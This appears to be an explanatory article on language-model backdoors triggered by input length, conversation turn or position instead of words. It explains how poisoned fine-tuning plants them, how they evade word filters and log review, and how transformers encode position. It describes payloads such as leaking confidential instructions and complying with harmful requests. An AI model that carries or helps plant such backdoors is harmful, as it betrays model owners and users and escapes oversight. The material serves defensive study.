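# Backdoors in language models that are triggered by length, position or dialogue turn instead of words

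## Backdoors, triggers and how they are measured

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour (the payload) that someone hides in the model during training and that appears only under a chosen condition (the trigger). Otherwise, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers. In an example from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a square of white pixels added to a picture makes the model return whatever label the attacker wants. When the attack moved to text, the trigger was usually a feature of the wording, such as a rare word, a phrase, a sentence pattern or a biblical style.

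*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the turn that a conversation has reached. A user can set off either backdoor with ordinary text, so a filter that searches for suspicious words or phrases would miss the trigger.

### A rare word that changes the answer

Length here means length in tokens. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" becomes four tokens ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon) from a vocabulary of 49,152.

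Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives it a general command of language, and fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. In both stages, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on the examples. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers often target the fine-tuning stage.

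Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort news stories into the four topics used in AG News, a standard test collection: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. An attacker adds training stories that begin with "cf", which rarely opens a news story, and labels them all World regardless of topic. This is data poisoning, and the share of such examples in the training data is the poisoning rate. The clean examples train the model to sort by topic. The poisoned examples contradict them, but the model can fit both sets by learning to answer World when a text starts with "cf" and to sort by topic otherwise. After training, it labels a football report Sports, but labels the same report World if "cf" is added to the front.

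A wrong topic label does little harm, but backdoors built the same way can cause other behaviors. Wen and colleagues trained models to disclose a developer's confidential instructions. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar also poisoned the models so that they agreed with the user when the question began with "Quartz ledger:".

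Testing such a model with ordinary questions would almost certainly never reveal the phrase. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ different four-token sequences, and an auditor who tried a million per second would need about 185,000 years to test them all. These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty because, as Khilar points out, near variants of a trigger plausibly work too. Even so, the search is large enough that defenders look for better methods than guessing.

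### The two aims, stated exactly

The attacker wants normal output when the trigger is absent and the payload when it is present. Wen and colleagues write the standard version of this goal as two conditions on a model *f*. For a clean input *x* with correct answer *y*, the model should give *f(x)* ≈ *y*. For *T(x)*, the same input with the trigger inserted, it should give *f(T(x))* = *y*<sub>target</sub>, the attacker's chosen answer.

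This notation has an assumption built into it, namely that a trigger is something one adds to a text. Lu and colleagues use a form that does without it. Let *g(x)* be 1 if the input meets the trigger condition and 0 if it does not, and let *r(x)* be the payload. The attacker then wants

$$
f(x) \approx \begin{cases} r(x), & g(x)=1 \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x), & g(x)=0 \end{cases}
$$

where *f*<sub>clean</sub> is the model as it would have been without the backdoor. The function *g* can test for "cf", but it can equally well test whether the input has at least a certain number of tokens, or whether the conversation has reached its ninth turn. The payload can be one fixed sentence or can depend on the input.

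The two versions also differ in what counts as normal behavior. A news classifier's output can be compared with a correct label. A chat reply has no single correct wording, so the natural standard is the clean model's reply to the same prompt.

### Success rate, clean accuracy and the base rate

Each aim has its own measure. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs meeting the trigger condition on which the payload appears:

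$$
\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that yield the payload}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}
$$

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that do not meet the condition. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes the success rate as a measure of the backdoor's strength and clean accuracy as a measure of its stealth. An owner will investigate a model that gets worse at its job, so an attack that ruins clean accuracy risks exposing the backdoor. The baseline for clean accuracy is the clean model's accuracy, not 100%. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor had a success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stayed at its earlier level of about 0.88.

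Clean accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms, though. If the news classifier fired its payload on one ordinary story in a hundred, its accuracy would drop by a percentage point at most, and the owner could easily attribute that to chance. Lu and colleagues therefore report what they call the Clean Rate, the share of non-target turns on which the model does not fire its payload.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the payload appearing. This is trivial when the payload is a label. For leaked instructions, Wen and colleagues used strict tests, such as an exact match between the output and the secret text. A payload that only makes answers less informative is harder to score, because ordinary answers also vary in quality.

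An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how often the same output appears when there is no backdoor. Suppose an accurate classifier with no backdoor sorts stories from four equally common topics. It will answer World about a quarter of the time, because a quarter of the stories are about world news. If the payload is the answer World, this clean model has an "attack success rate" of 25%. Wen and colleagues measured a rate of 25.00% for a clean version of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and 96.88% for a version with a backdoor triggered by one exact input length. The poisoning therefore raised the rate by about 72 percentage points.

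The correction can be much larger. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied attacks that use a writing style as the trigger. They ran restyled test texts through models trained only on clean data, which had no backdoor. On news stories rewritten in a biblical style, a clean version of BERT (an older language model from Google) gave the attacker's label more than four times in five. They found that some of the rewritten texts were so unlike the training data that the model misclassified them. In others, the rewriting had changed the meaning so that the attacker's label was now correct.

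| Trigger and task | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inserted trigger, film reviews (Shen and colleagues) | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Exact input length, news topics (Wen and colleagues) | 25.00% | 96.88% | 71.88 |
| Biblical style, news topics (Shen and colleagues) | 83.27% | 97.64% | 14.37 |

All three backdoored models score above 96%, and a reader who saw only that column would think the attacks about equally strong. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference instead. (The difference has a ceiling of its own: with a base rate of 25% it cannot exceed 75 points, so the length trigger in the table comes close to the maximum.)

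Another remedy, used in *BITE* (2022), is to count only test inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label. This excludes the stories that really are about world news, but it still counts mistakes that the clean model would also make. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) accounts for both by running the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered inputs.

Comparison with a clean model matters more for length triggers than for word triggers. With a word trigger, the tester can score the same story with and without the word. With a length trigger, the triggered and untriggered inputs have to be different stories, and long stories might be about world affairs more often than short ones. Only a clean model's score on the same long stories gives the right base rate. This problem mostly disappears when the payload is a fixed sentence written by the attacker,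 as in the main experiments of Lu and colleagues. A clean model would almost never produce that sentence, so the success rate needs no correction.

### Who can plant a backdoor

The attacker with the least access is a data provider, who contributes some of the training examples but has no control over the weights, the training settings or the deployed system. Wen and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who must know the format of the training data and be able to estimate how many tokens an example will have. For models trained on web text, the data provider may be an outsider. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace the pages' contents.

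An attacker can also alter the training code. Lu and colleagues consider a malicious insider, a contractor or a compromised software supplier who changes the routine that computes the model's error during fine-tuning. The stored training data are unchanged, so the owner can inspect every example and find nothing wrong.

An attacker who distributes a finished model has the most freedom. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) considers a practitioner who downloads a model from a public hub, or pays someone else to train it, and must decide whether to trust it. In that case, the attacker has also chosen the data and the training settings. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, warn about adaptors, which are small sets of extra weights that users download from public repositories such as Hugging Face to modify an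 existing model.

Backdoors concern many organisations because few train a language model from scratch. The rest take an open model, fine-tune it on data that came at least partly from elsewhere, and run it with other people's software. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor already in the model. NIST cites work in which backdoors survived both further fine-tuning and additional safety training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly the same whatever the size of the dataset, based on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters pre-trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at as few as 250 documents. That figure is for behaviour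 triggered by specific prompts, so it applies to length and turn triggers only by analogy.

### Who can set it off

The person who activates a backdoor may be the attacker or an accomplice, with no more access than any customer has. Wen and colleagues call this person the colluding user. For example, someone who has poisoned the model behind a public chatbot might send it an input that meets the trigger condition and get back a manipulated answer or the developer's confidential instructions. The victim is the model's owner, who trained and deployed the model in good faith.

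The person who activates the trigger may also be an unsuspecting user, in which case both the user and the model's owner are victims. This is unlikely to happen by accident when the trigger is a rare word, although an attacker can sometimes deliver the word by another route. Liu and colleagues report that in agents, which are models that act through external tools, a trigger can also take effect when it appears in material the agent reads while it works. An attacker doesn't need to deliver a length or turn trigger, because the conversation meets the condition at some point as the user keeps chatting.

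An attacker who is absent at that moment has to benefit another way. Wen and colleagues consider payloads that send private information out through a connected tool such as e-mail, but concede that the attack is less direct if no such tool exists or a person must approve each action. Lu and colleagues describe an attacker who may only want to insert advertisements into replies or degrade a competitor's service, which requires only control of the reply itself.

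Backdoors that users can trigger unknowingly do not fit the usual account well. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Its glossary adds that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it would degrade the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. But a data provider who chooses a length trigger needs no control over later inputs. A ninth turn is also not rare among people who hold long conversations with a chatbot, though it may well be rare among people who test one.

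## What separates a non-content trigger from a text-level one

Length and turn triggers differ from the older kinds in the information that decides whether the payload appears. In the older attacks, at least part of that information is in the words. Rarity does not separate the two groups, because attackers have also used common features of text as triggers. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor that responds to the present perfect tense, which occurs in 44% of the film reviews in one of the paper's test collections. The backdoor's success rate was only about 10% lower than with a much rarer tense.

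### Six families of text-level trigger

Chen and colleagues illustrate several families of triggers with one sentence from a film review: "Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideas." The correct rating is neutral, but after each change they made to the sentence, a model with the matching backdoor rated it strongly positive.

The simplest text-level trigger is a word. The attacker might replace "ideas" with "first" or add a string such as "cf". Rare words work better than common ones because common words also appear in clean texts.

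An invisible character leaves the sentence looking the same on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes zero-width characters, and Chen and colleagues used 24 of them as triggers. Inserting one into "ideas" made the tokenizer replace the word with its token for unknown words. The model learned to associate that token with the attacker's label.

A syntactic trigger is a grammatical form, such as the future perfect continuous, which turns "Manages to be original" into "Will have been managing to be original". Chen and colleagues also tried the passive voice. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on a dataset where 0.7% of the clean texts contained a passive, and 94.1% of the time on one where 3.0% did. They attribute the gap to the clean passives, because training on them weakens the link between the passive and the backdoor.

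A style trigger, such as the biblical rewriting that Shen and colleagues tested, does not depend on any one word or construction.

Other triggers depend on meaning. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks triggered by ordinary phrases about a topic, and one triggered by the year stated in the prompt. If the trigger is the topic, rewording the question does not remove it.

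The remaining family splits the trigger across several messages. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Tong and others that spreads trigger phrases over the turns of a conversation.

### Swapping the words and keeping the layout

In all six families, changing the words can remove the trigger. This suggests testing whether a trigger is non-content by replacing the words in an input while keeping the number of tokens and the arrangement of the messages the same. The trigger is non-content if no such replacement, on any input, changes whether the backdoor activates.

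To make this exact, treat the input as everything the model reads, which in a chatbot is a series of *m* messages. Message *i* has a role *r<sub>i</sub>* (system for the developer's instructions, user, or assistant for the model's own replies) and a length of *n<sub>i</sub>* tokens. The layout of an input *x* is the list of these pairs:

$$
\lambda(x) = \big((r_1,n_1),\,(r_2,n_2),\,\ldots,\,(r_m,n_m)\big)
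$$

Let *g(x)* again be 1 when the input meets the trigger condition and 0 when it does not. The trigger is non-content if

$$
\lambda(x)=\lambda(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g(x)=g(x') \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'
$$

and if *g* is 1 for some inputs and 0 for others. (Without the second condition, a rule that always fires would pass.) It is text-level if two inputs with the same layout can give different values of *g*.

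Length and turn triggers both pass this test because they can be computed from the layout. The turn number is the number of user messages. The total length is the sum of the *n<sub>i</sub>* plus the tokens added by the chat template, which is the format of role tags and separators that software uses to write out a conversation before the model reads it. The tags it adds depend on the roles and the number of messages. Wen and colleagues count length after the template is applied and leave out padding, the dummy tokens that fill an input up to a standard size and that the model ignores.

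Suppose a user asks a 40-token question about tax law, the model replies in 200 tokens, and the user follows up in 30. The conversation is 270 tokens long, excluding the chat template, so it meets a length trigger with a threshold of 250. A conversation about baking bread with the same message lengths also meets it, and both would meet a trigger set to the second turn. If the trigger were the phrase "capital gains", only the tax conversation could plausibly meet it.

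The lengths have to match in tokens, not words. In Khilar's example, "Quartz" takes two tokens and "ledger" takes one, so swapping one word for the other changes the number of tokens in the input.

### The text still has to change

Lengthening an input means adding text to it, so a 120-token news story contains different words from a 60-token one. Wen and colleagues describe their attack as working without modifying textual content, which is true in the sense that an attacker can pick an input that already has the right length. The criterion allows for the change in wording because it concerns which differences affect the trigger. If someone adds 60 tokens to the shorter story, a length trigger responds the same way whether the new sentences are about football or elections, while a text-level trigger responds only if they contain the right words, style or subject.

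Turn number is easier to isolate because one can split the same words into three user messages or nine, changing only the role tags and separators.

The criterion classifies a trigger by the rule the attacker intends, but a trained model may learn a different one. If an attacker lengthens the poisoned examples with repeated filler, the model might learn to respond to the filler. Wen and colleagues therefore avoided filler and abrupt cuts, and used texts that already had the required length or generated coherent ones. Experiments are needed to show whether their models learned a rule about length.

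A trained model also follows its rule imperfectly, so one has to compare how probable the payload is, not just whether it appears. Length triggers, for instance, fire on some inputs just short of the threshold. They are still non-content triggers as long as the probability of the payload depends on the token count and not on the words.

### Triggers that are hard to classify

Zero-width characters are a text-level trigger, even though a reader sees nothing unusual, as with a length trigger. They change the tokens that the model receives, and replacing those tokens with ordinary ones removes the trigger.

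A text-level trigger can also be about length. Imu and colleagues mention an attack that activates when a user asks for an answer of a certain length. The words of that request trigger the attack, regardless of how long the prompt is.

Their own attack has a text-level trigger, although it looks more like a turn trigger because it involves counting. A small program outside the model counts how many different words from a chosen list have appeared in the user's messages. As the count passes fixed limits, the program adds one of four hidden tokens to the input, and the model's reasoning deteriorates in stages. The model first omits a necessary step, then makes an error but still reaches the right answer, and finally gets the answer wrong as well. The count rises over a conversation much as the turn number does, but only if the user's messages contain the listed words. The model itself responds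 to the hidden token, which is also content.

In composite triggers, location is part of the condition. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts with two parts, an instruction and a text to process. One trigger word must appear somewhere in the instruction and another somewhere in the text. A model trained only on complete triggers may fire when it meets just one of the words, so Huang and colleagues added counterexamples with normal answers. Some lacked one of the words, while others had both words in the same part, the two words swapped, or a single word in the wrong part. On a task of recognising emotions in short messages, the attack then succeeded 100% of the time, and the model fired on fewer than 2.06% of inputs with an incomplete or misplaced trigger.

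The same two words can thus be harmless or active depending on their position. The trigger is still text-level, because it depends on where particular words appear, and replacing either one disables it.

Wen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also built hybrids, which require "cf" together with a minimum length or a certain turn. Such a rule is a product of two conditions,

$$
g(x) = h(\lambda(x)) \cdot k(x)
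$$

where *h* tests the layout and *k* tests for the word. As a whole it fails the criterion, since replacing "cf" switches it off, but one of its two parts is a non-content condition. For a defender this means that a filter which deletes "cf" will stop the hybrid. The two parts are also unequal in strength. In the first attempt by Wen and colleagues, the model began to respond to "cf" before the input was long enough, and they had to add more examples near the threshold to correct this.

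Some attacks place the trigger condition outside the model. The chat template that comes with a downloadable model is a small program. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered it to search the user's latest message for a chosen phrase and, if the phrase was there, insert a hidden instruction ahead of the developer's own. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, with no measurable loss on ordinary inputs. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a template that always adds a hidden instruction for the model to look for the trigger word or sentence.

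Both are text-level triggers in an unusual carrier. Neither attack exactly fits the usual definition of a backdoor, because nobody trains the behaviour into the model's weights. Fogel and colleagues note that the template language supports conditions and loops, so a malicious template could presumably also count messages. That would be a turn trigger with no error, but anyone who read the template could find it.

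The trigger word can also come from the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained models to comply with harmful requests if the word "dormant" had appeared in one of their own earlier replies. The attacker first asks an innocent question that is likely to bring up the word, perhaps about volcanoes or unused bank accounts, then makes the harmful request in a later message. None of the attacker's messages contains the trigger. Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 84% to 100% among conversations in which the model had said "dormant", which it did in 22% to 65% of attempts. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives an overall rate of 22% to 64%.

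Zhang and colleagues present this as a departure from earlier attacks, and they group length and turn triggers with word triggers because all of them need a fixed feature of the input. That grouping is useful for distinguishing who supplies the trigger, but not for working out what to look for. The model's earlier replies are part of the text the model processes, so searching the whole conversation for "dormant" would find the trigger. A word search would not find a length or turn trigger.

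A speaker's voice can also be a non-content trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models to produce the payload whenever a particular person speaks. One of the models produced it on 90.2% of that person's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. The speaker can say anything, and the transcript contains no trace of the trigger. This meets the criterion, with voice in place of layout, so non-content triggers are not limited to length and position.

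Krčo and colleagues also cite work in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model. No input produces the payload until the model is fine-tuned, after which ordinary inputs may. This trigger is neither text-level nor non-content, because it changes the model rather than the input. The same would be true of a backdoor that appears only after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. To find such a backdoor, a tester has to examine the model in the form people will use.

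### Where the word stands and whether anything stands there

If location can matter in a composite trigger, it might matter for ordinary trigger words too. Li, Han and colleagues tested this in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), using three known attacks on two open models. The payload was an answer to a harmful question that the model should have refused. They inserted the trigger word at the start, at a random place in the middle, or at the end of 50 such questions.

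| Model | Attack | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BadNet | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | VPI | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | SleeperAgent | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BadNet | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | VPI | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SleeperAgent | 58% | 34% | 48% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that the position of the word has minimal effect is somewhat too strong. In three of the six rows, the rates differ by at most 16 points, which could be chance with only 50 questions per position. In the other three, the gap is between 24 and 48 points, and VPI does badly at the end of the prompt in both models. Still, the payload appeared at every position, so none of these backdoors needs its word in one particular place.

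Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier. In BERT, their invisible characters worked every time at the start, middle and end of a text. In an older type of network that processes words one after another, a trigger that changed one character succeeded 100% of the time at the end but only 71.8% in the middle. When the trigger changed three characters, position hardly mattered, and the success rate was at least 99.6% everywhere.

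*Under the Skin*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), states the idealised rule for a word trigger. The backdoor activates if the trigger's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, occurs anywhere in the sequence. (They use this to carry a trigger over into another medium, by adjusting an image until the model represents part of it much as it would the trigger word.) For a trigger word *w* and an input with tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*, the rule is

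$$
g_{\text{word}}(x)=1 \iff x_i = w \ \text{ for some position } i
$$

A length trigger with threshold τ has the opposite form. An input has at least τ tokens exactly when there is a token at position τ:

$$
g_{\text{length}}(x)=1 \iff \text{position } \tau \text{ holds a token, whichever it is}
$$

A word trigger such as "cf" works wherever that token appears in the input. A length trigger depends on which positions are filled, regardless of the tokens that fill them. Rearranging the words of a 270-token input therefore affects neither trigger, but replacing "cf" with another token disables only the word trigger.

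### Accidental activation and what a log contains

An attacker controls the risk of accidental activation differently for each kind of trigger. For a word trigger, the risk depends on which word the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues counted how often candidate words occur in three collections of chatbot conversations, where one round is a user message and its reply. "Explain" appears in about 5% of rounds in each collection. "Dormant" appears in about one round in 5,000 in one collection and one in 520 in another. "Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, is rarer still, but it is hard to get a model to say the word without asking an odd-looking question.

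How often a length trigger fires by accident depends on how long people's inputs are. A threshold trigger fires on every input beyond the threshold, so the attacker sets the rate by choosing the threshold. A trigger that requires one exact length fires far less often. If input lengths were spread evenly between 1 and 1,000 tokens, it would fire on one input in a thousand.

An investigator reading the logs afterwards can find a word trigger in the text, provided that the logs keep invisible characters and any text the chat template added. With a length or turn trigger, the logs contain only ordinary conversation, so the investigator has to count the tokens or turns for each failure and notice that the counts match.

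| | Text-level trigger | Length or turn trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the signal | Characters, words, grammar, style or meaning | Number of tokens, or number of turns |
| Who supplies it | Usually the attacker or an accomplice; sometimes an ordinary user, a malicious template or the model itself | Anyone whose input is long enough, or who keeps the conversation going |
| What a log shows | The trigger itself, if the log is complete | Ordinary text; the trigger appears only after counting |
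| How precise it is | Often sharp for a rare word, though altered versions can also work | Length triggers also fire on some neighbouring lengths; turn triggers seldom fire on the wrong turn |
| How likely accidental activation is | Very unlikely for a rare word, common for an ordinary word or tense | Certain beyond a threshold or target turn, unlikely for one exact length |

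## How a transformer knows where a token stands and how long the input is

A length trigger can work only if the number of tokens affects what the model computes. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, get this number as a by-product of handling word order rather than as a separate input, because the position of the last token is also the length of the input.

### Why attention alone ignores word order

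A transformer turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. The revised vectors are the model's hidden states. Each layer moves information between tokens through self-attention.

For every token, the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position *m*, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token *n*, which gives a score *s<sub>mn</sub>*. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer then takes the weighted average of the values:

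$$
a_{mn}=\frac{e^{s_{mn}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{mk}}},\qquad o_m=\sum_n a_{mn}v_n
$$

A layer runs several of these calculations side by side. Each one is an attention head and has its own weights.

Neither sum depends on the order of its terms, so shuffling the input doesn't change the output each token receives. Wen and colleagues give the example of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which such a network could not tell apart. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that without positional information, BERT would become a bag-of-words model, registering which words occur but not their order.

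### Added vectors and distance penalties

The most direct remedy is a table with one vector for each position. The model adds the vector for position *t* to the vector of the token there, so that *z<sub>t</sub>* = *x<sub>t</sub>* + *p<sub>t</sub>* in the notation of *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026). GPT-3 learned these vectors in training along with its other weights. In such a model, the last token of a 90-token input carries the vector for position 90 from the start, so any later layer can use the input's length. However, the model cannot process inputs with more tokens than the table has positions.

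Other methods encode the distance between two tokens instead. ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), which the open model BLOOM uses, leaves the token vectors alone and subtracts a penalty from each attention score:

$$
s_{mn}=q_m\cdot k_n-c\,(m-n)
$$

The penalty is the distance multiplied by a positive constant *c*, so a token twice as far back has twice the penalty. Google's T5 uses a similar scheme but looks up the adjustment in a learned table, which treats all distances above a limit as equal.

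### Rotary position embedding

Most open models now use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position index. Let *q* be one such pair from the query at position *m*, *k* the matching pair from the key at position *n*, and θ the rotation per position. Writing *R*(α) for a rotation by the angle α, the pair adds this amount to the attention score:

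$$
\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big)=|q|\,|k|\cos\big((m-n)\theta+\varphi\big)
$$

Here φ is the angle between *q* and *k* before any rotation, which depends on the content of the two tokens. The positions appear only in the term (*m* − *n*)θ. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) derives the same term with complex numbers, but geometry also explains it. The dot product of two points depends on their distances from the origin and the angle between them. Rotation doesn't change the distances, and rotating both points by the same extra amount doesn't change the angle.

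If a pair rotates by 0.1 radian per position and the input has 90 tokens, RoPE turns the first token by 0.1 radian and the last by 9.0, a difference of 8.9. The table shows how three changes affect that difference. Its last column gives the cosine for φ = 0.

| Change | Positions of first and last token | Angle between them, in radians | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 90 | 8.9 | −0.87 |
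| Add 40 to every index | 41 and 130 | 8.9 | −0.87 |
| Double every index | 2 and 180 | 17.8 | 0.50 |
| Add one token to the input | 1 and 91 | 9.0 | −0.91 |

Adding 40 to every index has no effect. Doubling every index doubles the angle, although the text is the same, and one more token changes the angle by only 0.1. (Wen and colleagues used shifts and stretches of this kind to find out what their backdoor responds to.)

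One pair cannot measure length by itself. A full turn is about 6.28 radians, so this pair comes back to nearly the same angle every 63 tokens and hardly distinguishes a distance of 89 from one of 26. RoPE avoids the ambiguity by giving each pair its own speed. In the standard version, which *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) sets out, a head with *d* dimensions has the speeds

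$$
\theta_b=10000^{-2b/d},\qquad b=0,1,\ldots,\tfrac{d}{2}-1
$$

The fastest pair turns by one radian at each token. The slowest turns by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian and needs tens of thousands of tokens to complete a rotation. Together, the pairs work like the hands of a clock, with the slow ones giving the rough distance and the fast ones making it exact.

These speeds affect how sharp a length trigger can be. Wen and colleagues say length triggers also fire at neighbouring lengths because RoPE gives adjacent positions similar encodings. The encodings are similar in the slow pairs, but the fastest pair separates position 89 from position 90 by almost 60 degrees. The model therefore has the information it needs for a sharp boundary, but it may not use it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) builds on earlier observations that trained models rely mostly on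 the slow pairs, which would support Wen and colleagues' explanation. The explanation is still an inference, and testing it would require planting the same backdoor in models with different encodings and comparing the boundaries.

### From distances to the length of the input

RoPE supplies only the distances between tokens, but the distance from the last token to the first is enough to determine the input's length, because it is one less than the number of tokens. A language model can use this distance when it predicts the next token, since it computes that prediction from the hidden state at the last position.

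A head can use this distance only if the first token is the same in every input. The attention score also depends on content, through φ and the sizes of *q* and *k*, so if the first token varied, the head could not separate the effect of the token from the effect of the distance. Many models happen to meet this condition because their software puts a special start token in front of every text.

The start token's hidden state is constant as well. Models that write text one token at a time have a causal mask, which limits each token to itself and the tokens before it, so the first token's hidden state depends on that token alone. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found that this state did not vary across eight prompts in any layer they measured of two open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They also found that some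 heads direct most of their attention to the start token, wherever it is. When they moved it to position 8, at least one head in each model they tried gave it more than 90% of its attention.

Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, has no start token, so the hidden state at its first position changes with the opening word. This may make little difference in a chatbot whose chat template opens every conversation with the same tag, since that tag serves as a fixed first token.

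A length trigger could rely on a head at the last position that compares its query with the start token's key. The score depends on the distance between them, so the start token gets a different weight in a 60-token input than in a 120-token one. The head's weighted average passes this difference on to later layers, and poisoned fine-tuning connects it to the payload. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* gives some support for treating the first tokens as a reference point. It shows that the causal mask increases their influence from layer to layer, which counteracts RoPE's slight weakening of that influence at long distances.

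Nobody has traced this path in a backdoored model, however, and one result suggests that position information is spread more widely across the network. When Ruscio and colleagues switched off the 52 heads in Llama-3.2-1B that attend most to the first token, their measure of absolute position in the attention scores fell by 8%. Switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. A defender therefore probably cannot remove position information by disabling a few heads.

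### The causal mask as a second source of position

The causal mask conveys position even without positional encodings, because it changes how many terms go into the softmax sum. Suppose a head gives every available token the same score. The token at position *t* then gives each of *t* tokens a weight of 1/*t*. If the start token has a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0, the head's output is exactly 1/*t*, from which a later step can recover *t*. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that attention treats all token orders alike unless it has a causal mask.

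Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of a masked transformer can compute the absolute position of every token without positional encoding, and that later layers can derive relative distances from it. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training finds them.

A signal of the form 1/*t* changes less and less from one position to the next. It changes by 0.17 between positions 2 and 3, by about 0.0001 between 89 and 90, and by about 0.000001 between 999 and 1,000. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that a model needs rapidly growing weights to distinguish such neighbours. In a long input, the mask could therefore support a rough threshold much more easily than an exact length.

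Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position matters in models that use RoPE. For each head, they first predicted the attention scores from the distance between the two tokens, then added the tokens' absolute positions and recorded how much more of the variance they could explain. For the first five positions in the text, the gain was between 25 and 31 percentage points in the three models. Between positions 50 and 100 it was about 1 point, and after position 200 it was 0.3. When they removed the causal mask, the average gain fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size. (They removed it from models that had learned to work with it, which disturbs the whole computation, so this gives only a rough idea of the mask's share.)

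A backdoor set to trigger at 90 tokens is therefore more likely to rely on relative distance. It could still use the other signal, because training can amplify a signal that has only a small effect on a clean model's attention.

### Models that never had a positional encoding

If the mask carries position, a model should be able to work without a position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that it can in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with and without encodings and compared their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, where lower is better. The largest model reached 13.10 without an encoding, 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi.

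The model without an encoding was tested with a probe to see whether it had recovered the positions. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. At the first layer the probe did no better than guessing. Within four layers it could predict position, apparently better than in the ALiBi model, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as in the model with learned position vectors. In a sample of 512-token texts, its predictions were more accurate near the start than further on, as expected from a 1/*t* signal.

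The model also used what it had learned about order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a given word, the model's average error on that word rose from about 4 to about 11. They also trained a model that has no causal mask and fills in missing words using the text on both sides. It reached a perplexity of 4.06 with learned position vectors and 147.18 without them. The causal mask is therefore the likely source of position information in the other models.

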